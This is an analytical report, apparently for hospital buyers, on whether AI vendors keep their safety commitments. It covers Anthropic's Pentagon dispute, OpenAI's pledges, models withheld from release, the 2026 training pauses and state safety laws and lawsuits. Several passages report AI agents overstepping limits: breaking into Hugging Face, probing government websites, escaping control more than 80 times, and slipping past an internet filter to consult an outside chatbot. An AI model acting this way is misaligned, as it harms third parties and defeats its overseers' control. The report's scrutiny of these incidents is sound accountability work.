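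US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for this work was looser than its ordinary one and allowed even offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these two limits and could not see what the department asked Claude to do.

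In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the department's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, its partners and other agencies, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

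Amodei refused in public on 26 February. Fortune (2026) reported that he complained the department's latest contract language had made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses. Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause two days earlier. The company abandoned one well-known promise and stood by another in the same week, which is a good reason to judge a vendor's promises one at a time.

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and within hours OpenAI had a deal with the Pentagon.

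CSET points out that signals can be costly by accident. Anthropic may have doubted that Hegseth would carry out his threat. If so, its first refusal is weak evidence to a buyer of how much it was willing to lose. But later that day, after seeing the orders, Anthropic repeated the refusal, saying in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. The second refusal is better evidence because Anthropic then had a much clearer idea of what it stood to lose.

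### Two courts, two answers

The department designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. She observed that the department was free to choose another supplier. She also doubted that officials feared sabotage, partly because of an email from Emil Michael, the department's technology chief. One day after the department finalised the designation, he wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

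Anthropic lost its challenge to the other designation in the Court of Appeals for the DC Circuit, which refused to suspend it in April and upheld it on 25 September (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The two judges in the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", but they held that the law's application depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

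The department has a respectable argument. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A commander planning an operation would reasonably want to know that the software will do what the law allows. But this argument assumes that Anthropic might really enforce its limits, since the department would have had much less to fear from a usage policy that was only for show.

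The Washington ruling lets the department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but it does not bar Claude from the rest of the government. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to a rehearing.

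The two sides still describe the terms differently. On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions would be much wider than the two Anthropic says it insisted on. The California court's account of the negotiations supports Anthropic on this point.

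### What the refusal cost, and what it earned

The agreement with the department was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that rate, the agreement would bring in about 0.15% of the company's revenue. Anthropic was smaller when it refused, but its future was never likely to depend on this contract alone.

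The threatened losses were far larger. In the California case, Anthropic presented evidence that if the government's measures took full effect, its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients would fall by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government did not rebut this. But Judge Lin suspended the broadest measures within a month of the designation, so Anthropic did not suffer the full loss, and its actual loss is unclear. The Clearinghouse says that the department cancelled the contracts, but the government argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts.

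Anthropic warned in its IPO prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra contractual protections, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

The refusal also brought Anthropic much favourable attention. Booth reported that on 28 February, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's American store. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, the company had raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had ever raised by going public, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The dispute did not deter investors altogether, but nobody can say whether Anthropic would have raised more or less without it.

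Anthropic's conduct is consistent with sincerity. It refused an explicit demand from a powerful customer, the Department of War, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) also offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost during the transition.

Hegseth offered a commercial explanation for the refusal when he called it "corporate virtue-signaling". Anthropic sells itself as the careful AI company, and in January Amodei had published an essay calling for "bright red lines" on the same subjects. A retreat a month later would have embarrassed him in front of customers and his staff. The two restrictions Anthropic kept were also, conveniently, easy for the public to understand and support.

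This reading explains the first refusal fairly well, but the second less well. By then Anthropic faced a hostile president and a possible loss of billions of dollars, and a company that cared only about money would probably have looked for a face-saving compromise. Anthropic did keep negotiating, as Michael's email shows, so perhaps it was looking for one. On balance, the episode is good evidence that Anthropic would accept financial losses to keep these two limits.

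This evidence is of limited use to a hospital. It suggests that Anthropic will enforce a rule about misuse against an important customer, but it is almost no help in judging whether the company would promptly report a fault in its models. A vendor's principles can also create problems for its customers. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), warns that government contractors who rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption unless the company wins its case.

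### The computing power OpenAI promised to safety research

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this work over the next four years. Every AI developer was short of compute, meaning computing power, and OpenAI could not use the team's share to train or run its products.

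The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and Altman agreed in reply that the company had much more to do. A few days later, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests (*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*, 2024). His sources were about half a dozen unnamed people familiar with the team.

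The wording of OpenAI's promise makes it hard to tell whether the company broke it. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 chips by July 2023. It might have meant that the team would have 20 of them throughout the four years, or that the team would get a fifth of the total at some point before July 2027. On the second reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing in the first ten months without breaking its word. Dissolving the team didn't necessarily break the promise either, because OpenAI had promised the computing power to the problem and could have given it to other researchers working on it. But if OpenAI still intended to keep the promise, it could have said so and published a figure.

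A charitable explanation is that the people who made the promise meant it and then lost the argument inside the company. Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive in November 2023, Altman was back within days, and Sutskever left the board. A promise that depends on one executive's influence can fail without anyone having lied. A less charitable explanation is that the pledge was useful mainly for recruiting when OpenAI announced it. The announcement invited machine-learning researchers to apply to join the team, and a fifth of the company's computing power would have been a strong attraction.

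A breach of Anthropic's promise would have been easier to see than a breach of OpenAI's, so the two cases don't establish that Anthropic keeps difficult promises and OpenAI does not. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful uses", the department would probably have announced it by the weekend. No outsider could see how many chips the Superalignment team was using, and the public heard about the shortage only because people close to the team talked. In the earlier test of the consequences of a breach, *p* was close to 1 for Anthropic and quite low for OpenAI. Two companies with the same degree of sincerity might have behaved just as differently.

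### Models too dangerous to release

Developers sometimes withhold a finished model because of what it might do. This looks like the clearest kind of sacrifice, since the company has already paid to build the model. The table lists two recent cases and two older ones.

| Model | What the developer did | Its reason | What it gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Released a small version in February and the full one in November | People might misuse it, for example to produce fake news | Very little revenue, since OpenAI had no products to sell |
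| First Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | Kept it for research until March 2023 | A public release might speed up progress in AI capabilities | A possible lead over ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | Gave selected organisations access from April, for defensive security work | Its ability to find weaknesses in software | Revenue from selling it to everyone |
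| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) | Shelved a public release planned for October | It did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | Sales of an upgrade, with GPT-6 Astra already released |

Critics of such decisions say that calling a model too dangerous to release is good advertising for it. If they are right, holding a model back is much weaker evidence of sincerity than the earlier example suggested. Suppose favourable publicity raises the share of sincere vendors that would hold a model back only from 60% to 70%, because most of those willing to do it would have done so anyway. It might raise the share of insincere vendors from 30% to 60%, because publicity is what they want. The buyer's estimate that the vendor is sincere is then 0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.6), or about 54%, hardly better than the 51% from the free pledge. The vendor still gives up sales, but the publicity makes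 up for most of that loss if the vendor is insincere.

The critics' best example is GPT-2, which OpenAI withheld in full in February 2019. Its 2018 charter had said that safety concerns would reduce what it published, so the decision was consistent with a stated intention. Withholding the model also made a modest text generator famous. In August, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, announced that they had reproduced the full model for about $50,000 of computing, so the restriction was not keeping it from anyone with a moderate budget. When OpenAI released the full version in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. By then it had also set up a profit-making arm and raised $1 billion from Microsoft. It would be unfair to infer that OpenAI invented the danger, because it could not have known in February how people would use the model, and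 a staged release is a sensible way to find out. But OpenAI gave up so little by withholding the model that an insincere company could readily have done the same.

The first Claude is better evidence of sincerity, because Anthropic did not advertise its decision at the time. According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company trained the model in spring 2022, chose to use it for safety research, and began deploying it once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. If Claude was good enough to sell in 2022, Anthropic gave up a chance to be first in what became an enormous market. But this is Anthropic's own account, published only when it had a product to sell. Outsiders can't tell how ready the model was, or whether a small company could have afforded to serve millions of users.

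Claude Mythos Preview is harder to judge. Anthropic announced it on 7 April 2026 with Project Glasswing, a programme to use the model for defensive cybersecurity. The most relevant promise is Anthropic's commitment in Seoul not to release a model whose severe risks it could not contain. There is decent evidence that the model was powerful. Michael, who was then defending the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because of its ability to find and patch vulnerabilities. He had no obvious reason to help Anthropic market the model. METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version could complete half of the software tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours.

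None of this refutes the charge, though, because the critics can accept that Mythos was dangerous and still say that restricting it was good business. The programme also helped Anthropic politically. The company briefed senior officials before the launch and committed resources at no cost to national security customers. On 17 April, seven weeks after the president had banned its products, Amodei had what the company called "productive and constructive" talks at the White House.

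Restricting a model also hurts a developer in ways that publicity does not make up for. In June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Nobody has shown that Anthropic's warnings about Mythos led to this, and the shutdown is not evidence of sincerity because the company was complying with an order. Still, a developer that tells officials its models are dangerous must expect some officials to act on the warning, which should make the strategy less attractive to a company that only wants attention.

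GPT-6.1 Astra is a different case because OpenAI's reason for shelving it does not flatter the product. Reuters summarised the Wall Street Journal's report of the decision in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). As with OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor, publicity is a poor explanation for the decision. But OpenAI still had good commercial reasons to make it. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face only two months earlier, another incident involving a public product could have been ruinous, and a hospital would not have wanted the software anyway. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, which customers could not previously assume. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI would hold back a model that worked well and was dangerous only to other people.

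When a vendor says it has held back a model, a buyer can ask whether the vendor announced the decision while it was giving up sales or the decision came out later. The buyer can also ask whether the vendor has kept holding the model back after a competitor released something similar. A vendor seeking publicity gets most of it on the first day, so it has little reason to keep losing sales after that.

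### The training pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work on new models in the late summer of 2026.

| Company | What it paused | How long | Who said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning aimed at preparing its latest models for release | Two weeks | OpenAI, on 18 August |
| OpenAI, August | The largest reinforcement learning run it had planned | Until 28 August | OpenAI, in *Path to Astra* (2026) |
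| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) |
| OpenAI, September | "All other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models | No fixed end | OpenAI, in a report published by 25 September |

The right-hand column is the weak point, because the widespread newspaper coverage of these pauses relayed what the companies had announced. A customer can't tell whether a developer is training its next model in a given week. An embedded evaluator could quickly find out by reading the records of what the company's computers were doing, and a customer could reasonably ask for such a check next time.

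OpenAI's safety framework commits OpenAI to safeguards during development, not just before release, for any model that reaches its highest threshold, called Critical. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level for hacking, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its strengthened controls. The longer pauses followed the Hugging Face attack, which had shown that OpenAI's existing controls were inadequate. Anthropic no longer had a general pledge to pause by then, so when it paused, its policy did not clearly require it to.

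The August pauses were probably not very expensive. A company can use idle chips for other work, and two weeks is short for a project that takes many months. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after restarting its largest run, so the pauses can't have delayed that model by much. OpenAI's agents had also just attacked another business, and even an insincere company might well have paused to avoid the legal trouble and lost customers that a second attack could bring.

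The September pause was more serious because it was broader and had no end date. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent in a training run had slipped past an internet filter on 20 September and consulted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to summer incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards. An open-ended pause is a bigger sacrifice than a two-week one because competitors can use the extra time. But OpenAI decides when it is confident, so it could have resumed training as soon as the delay began to hurt.

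The wording of that pause needs as careful a reading as any other promise. OpenAI said it had paused work in which models use tools, such as a web browser or another program, though many headlines reported that it had stopped training its latest models. It defined tools broadly, so the pause may have covered nearly everything that mattered. Read literally, though, it still allowed the company to train a model that had no tools.

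Whether either company would pause again may depend on what its competitors are doing. Amodei called in September for the industry to slow down together, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. thezvi reads the prospectus Anthropic published the following month as making clear that it will not slow down alone, because its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI and it believes it would otherwise lose to its rivals. He also thinks Anthropic plays down in the document how much it would pay for safety. Vendors like to tell customers that they will put safety before profit, but investors would pay for that, so a buyer has reason to check whether the vendor has told investors the same thing in its prospectus.

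## What the law adds to a vendor's promise

Customers who relied on a vendor's safety promise have usually had less legal protection than investors misled by a prospectus, but two kinds of law can now make such a promise expensive to break. Several recent statutes require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Much older consumer-protection laws prohibit deceptive claims, including voluntary ones.

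### Laws that hold developers to their own frameworks

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was the first of three similar state laws. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report with each new frontier model. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a developer can owe a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident, or does not follow its own framework. A promise in the framework therefore becomes a legal duty, even though the developer chose the wording.

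New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027. Starting on 1 January 2028, the Illinois law requires large developers to publish frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models in these states and everywhere else.

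The European Union's AI Act treats the most capable general-purpose models as posing "systemic risk". A Code of Practice sets out one way for their developers to comply with the Act. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined, but developers that don't sign must still comply another way.

| Law | Who must comply | What the developer must publish | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
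| California SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | A safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Much the same documents | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same companies | A safety framework, from 2028 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
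| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Under the code, summaries of the framework and model reports, where these help to reduce systemic risk | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

These laws do not cover most of what a hospital worries about. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Software that invented drug allergies for one patient at a time would fall outside this definition, however many patients it eventually harmed. The specialist vendor selling it is also probably too small to be a large developer, and may not train a frontier model at all.

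California's legislators also narrowed the bill before passing it. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, amendments exempted misleading statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Under the amendments, developers must give the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use only internally, but don't have to publish those assessments. Customers might therefore learn little from the required documents about internal tests like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The amendments also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which could matter to embedded evaluators if the law treats them as contractors.

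### Eight minutes of revenue

Anthropic's revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 is about $127,000 a minute. Eight minutes of that revenue would cover California's maximum penalty for one violation, and 24 minutes would cover Illinois's maximum for a repeat violation, which Latham & Watkins (2026) give as $3 million.

The invented vendor in the earlier test stood to gain $200 million by breaking its promise. Even if California were certain to catch the vendor, the state would have to prove 200 violations and win the maximum penalty of $1 million for each to cancel out that gain. That maximum also looks small beside the harm the law is meant to prevent, since it is a thousandth of the damage that counts as catastrophic.

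California considered much larger penalties. Amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the committee's analysis. An earlier proposal, described in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, would have allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the model's computing power for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, those maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million.

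The maximum European fine is large enough to matter to a frontier developer. Three per cent of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter rate would be about $2 billion, although the Act uses the previous year's turnover, so the ceiling for a company growing this fast would be lower. Under the Act, the Commission could fine these developers from August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it will use the power.

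SB 53 does even less to stop a developer from weakening its promises openly. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but needs no one's permission. In the test, the law adds something to *L*, what a developer loses if someone detects a secret breach, and almost nothing to *A*, what it loses by amending openly. Illinois's auditors should raise *p*, the chance of detection, but not before 2028. A hospital that signs a three-year contract in early 2027 would be a year into it when the audit requirement began.

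The state laws give customers documents but no right to enforce them. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty under SB 53, and the same is true in Illinois. A hospital that had relied on a framework its vendor violated would receive none of the money. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) predicts that the new documents will change how businesses check and contract with their vendors. That seems likely, but buyers will have to check the documents and negotiate the contracts themselves.

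European law gives slightly more to companies that build a general-purpose model into their own products, because the Act requires the model's developer to supply them with technical documentation. A specialist vendor could learn about the model's limitations from this documentation, but the hospital would still have to ask the vendor to pass the information on. Signatories of the code send their full frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, so European regulators will see more than customers do.

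The state laws also may not last. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks.

### Did OpenAI break its framework?

The Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks AI companies' safety policies, alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes the group's case. The model was the first that OpenAI had classified as having "High" capability in cybersecurity, and Midas says this classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said in the introduction to its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but on page 29 it acknowledged that its measures might not appear to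 meet the framework's standard.

According to Gallagher, OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". OpenAI said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model also capable of long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to work on its own for long periods. It did not think the model had this capability, but said it had no robust way to evaluate that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

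OpenAI's reading makes some sense, because a misaligned model can probably do more damage if it works for days without supervision. But on this reading, the safeguards depended on a condition that OpenAI could not reliably test. Customers could not have known that from the word "High", and would reasonably have expected the classification to trigger the safeguards.

SB 53 was already in force when OpenAI released the model, so if Midas is right, OpenAI may also have broken the law. Nobody independent could settle the dispute before the release. The attorney general could still sue OpenAI, but he would have to persuade a judge that Midas reads the framework correctly. In a contract dispute, courts often interpret an ambiguous term against the party that wrote it. It is unclear whether a court would do the same with a safety framework, and until one decides, a developer has a reason to keep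 parts of its framework vague.

Midas had a similar argument with Google in the same month. Google's framework calls for evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On 12 February, Google released an update to its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. When Midas asked about new evaluations, Google said that its evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied. It later said that its further evaluations had confirmed the model was safe to launch. That may be true, but customers had not seen those evaluations. A regulator trying to prove a breach would first have to establish what counts as "material".

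### Why a binding promise may shrink

If a law punishes developers for breaking their promises but lets them decide what to promise, the safest framework for them is a vague one. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework rather than submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy as the framework it would be legally bound to follow. According to Gallagher, the new document is much thinner and defines levels of risk without attaching any binding safeguards to them. The detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, so when Anthropic later dropped its pledge to pause, it was changing a document it had not put forward for enforcement.

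Gallagher takes this as a sign that Anthropic tried to commit to as little as possible under the law. A kinder interpretation is that a company trying out ambitious rules may need somewhere to publish them without risking a penalty whenever one proves impractical. Anthropic could, after all, have published only the thin document and withdrawn the other. Either way, the promises most worth having are in the document that the law does least to enforce, although a false statement about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk could still violate SB 53.

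The $1 million penalty is probably too small to explain this caution by itself. If a developer promised to repair any failed safeguard within 30 days and expected to miss the deadline once in 20 repairs, the expected penalty would be at most $50,000 per repair, which a frontier developer would hardly notice. It would care more about a public finding that it had broken its own safety rules, having to hand over internal records in a lawsuit, and customers who might use the finding against it. It would avoid most of that risk by promising only to make repairs "promptly".

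xAI's experience shows how awkward a precise promise can be. In August 2025, before SB 53 took effect, xAI published a rule that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI said that the rule did not apply because the model was for coding. Midas could identify the problem easily because xAI had published a number, and another company's lawyers might conclude that the number was the mistake. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%. Perhaps the rule made xAI improve its models, or perhaps xAI improved only their performance on the test.

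Audits won't solve this. Gallagher points out that an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed its compliance framework, since Anthropic designed it to be easy to pass. Illinois's audits could have the same result for any developer that writes a framework that is just as easy. Larger penalties could make matters worse by giving developers more reason to promise less.

Alternatively, someone other than the vendor could write the minimum standard. Gallagher gives the example of American accounting, in which companies follow rules from a private expert board that a federal regulator oversees. She also cites the policy writer Dean Ball, who considers SB 53's lack of detailed requirements a strength because AI changes too fast for policymakers to define the best practices. He is probably right about technical methods, but a legislature could require a framework to name a test, a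 threshold and a response without deciding which test of hacking ability is best. Vendors could still set bad thresholds under such a rule, but outsiders could see them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Under consumer-protection law, by contrast, a company can be liable for a claim it made anywhere, including in a blog post. Texas used this kind of law to investigate Pieces Technologies over its hallucination rate, so it also applies to the specialist vendors that the frontier laws mostly leave out.

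On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) cites two laws. One is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The other covers public nuisances, which are, roughly, activities that endanger or seriously disturb the public. The title page does not cite SB 53, though the state can also use the Unfair Competition Law against a company that has violated another statute.

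Bonta alleges that several of OpenAI's assurances about safety misled its customers and the public.

| What OpenAI assured people, according to Bonta | What he alleges |
|---|---|
| It had appropriate safeguards throughout the development of its products | It deliberately left out or removed the protections of its public models during training and experiments |
| It kept its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs, in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that agents had escaped |
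| Its research environments were secure enough to stop models from breaking out and causing damage | It has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing |

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. The state says it will prove all of these claims, but it makes most of them "based on information and belief", the usual wording for things a plaintiff does not know first-hand. Bonta says the figure of 80 comes from OpenAI, but it is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and an agent that took over a server might each count as one loss of control.

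OpenAI disputes the state's account. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. OpenAI also says that it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to an OpenAI agent that hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal in June.

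The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI obstructed the investigation. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas with a little public information, some blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it gave several briefings. These accounts could both be true, because a company can brief officials repeatedly without answering their detailed questions. A judge could compare the questions in the subpoenas with OpenAI's answers.

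### What the suit could change

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the ones he considers risky, and pay civil penalties, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Unfair Competition Law allows up to $2,500 per violation, far less than SB 53's $1 million, but the total depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted one for each of 400,000 customers who had read a misleading statement, the maximum would be $1 billion, though a judge could choose a far smaller sum.

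The state may find it easier to prove deception under this law than under SB 53. It must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive people, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive them. Under SB 53, a developer can defend a misleading statement by showing that the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This difference could matter here because OpenAI claims its leaders did not know the significance of the early signs.

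Vague statements are also hard to challenge as deceptive. A company can argue that a word like "robust" is puffery, a general boast that nobody would take as a factual claim, and courts often agree. A claim like "We monitor every test" is much easier to prove false, so the law gives vendors another reason to avoid being specific with customers. Deception law is also better suited to claims about what a company does now than to promises it later changes. If Anthropic meant its pledge to pause when it made it, and announced the change openly, a state would have trouble showing that the pledge was deceptive.

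The public nuisance claim does not have this drawback, because it concerns the danger OpenAI allegedly created, whether or not it promised anything. A company cannot avoid such a claim by publishing a vaguer framework. The state would still have to persuade a court that the old doctrine of public nuisance covers careless testing of AI models, and it is too early to say whether it can.

The suit's most useful result for customers might be information. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead to court-ordered safeguards, or to a fuller account of what happened through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. Discovery could reveal what else OpenAI knows and has not published, which customers cannot force it to disclose. But as Myrow notes, a settlement before trial could prevent much of this from becoming public.

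Bonta described the case again in his newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). No court had yet tested the allegations. A hospital gets nothing directly from the suit at this stage, and any penalties would go to public funds. The hospital should also be careful about treating the suit as proof that OpenAI is less safe than its competitors, because Bonta has said that his office was also examining Anthropic, and a state can only sue over incidents it has heard about.

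### Florida's suit and the federal investigation

Florida had sued OpenAI five months earlier, on 1 June. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, called the case the first of its kind by a state. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT and marketed it aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By the time California sued, at least eight states were suing over harm the chatbot had allegedly done to its users. OpenAI said in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model.

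The Florida claims are closer to a hospital's worry about bad medical output, because they concern a released product and users can at least describe the responses they got from ChatGPT. The California case concerns experiments that customers never saw, which makes its claims closer to the promises in a safety framework.

Florida also sued Sam Altman personally. This could matter more than the size of a fine, because a penalty that is small for a company can be large for an executive. An executive who might have to defend a safety statement in court has more reason to check that it is true before approving it. The state still has to prove its allegations against both Altman and the company.

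The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the national law against deceptive business practices, has opened an investigation of the whole AI industry. An FTC official confirmed that it covers Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, Reuters reported on 30 September. Myrow says the investigation followed the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Such investigations can take years, according to Myrow.

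The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It more often obtains an order that forbids the practice, and can seek penalties if the company violates the order. So the Cato Institute's suggestion that the FTC could punish a company for breaking the White House Accord is true only in a limited sense, because the first broken promise would probably bring an order rather than a fine. Customers receive nothing from the investigation while it continues. In future, a hospital could check whether a vendor is under an FTC order, since an order would impose specific duties that the vendor could not change on its own.

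### The agreement OpenAI negotiated with California

OpenAI already has one set of safety commitments that it cannot simply rewrite. In 2025 it needed to satisfy the office of California attorney general Rob Bonta before restructuring as a more conventional company. Bonta allowed the change after signing a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by Politico.

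The frontier laws let OpenAI decide alone what to promise, but in the agreement the state could press for commitments because it had something OpenAI wanted. OpenAI would also normally need the state's consent to weaken those commitments, so *A* is much higher for them than for OpenAI's safety framework, which the company can revise whenever it likes.

The agreement's content is less impressive, because a committee inside the company can review every model and still approve a dangerous one. It is also unclear whether "each model" includes the experimental versions that attacked Hugging Face. In May 2026, well before the attack, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations asked Bonta to revisit the agreement, arguing that it did not adequately protect OpenAI's nonprofit mission (the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026)).

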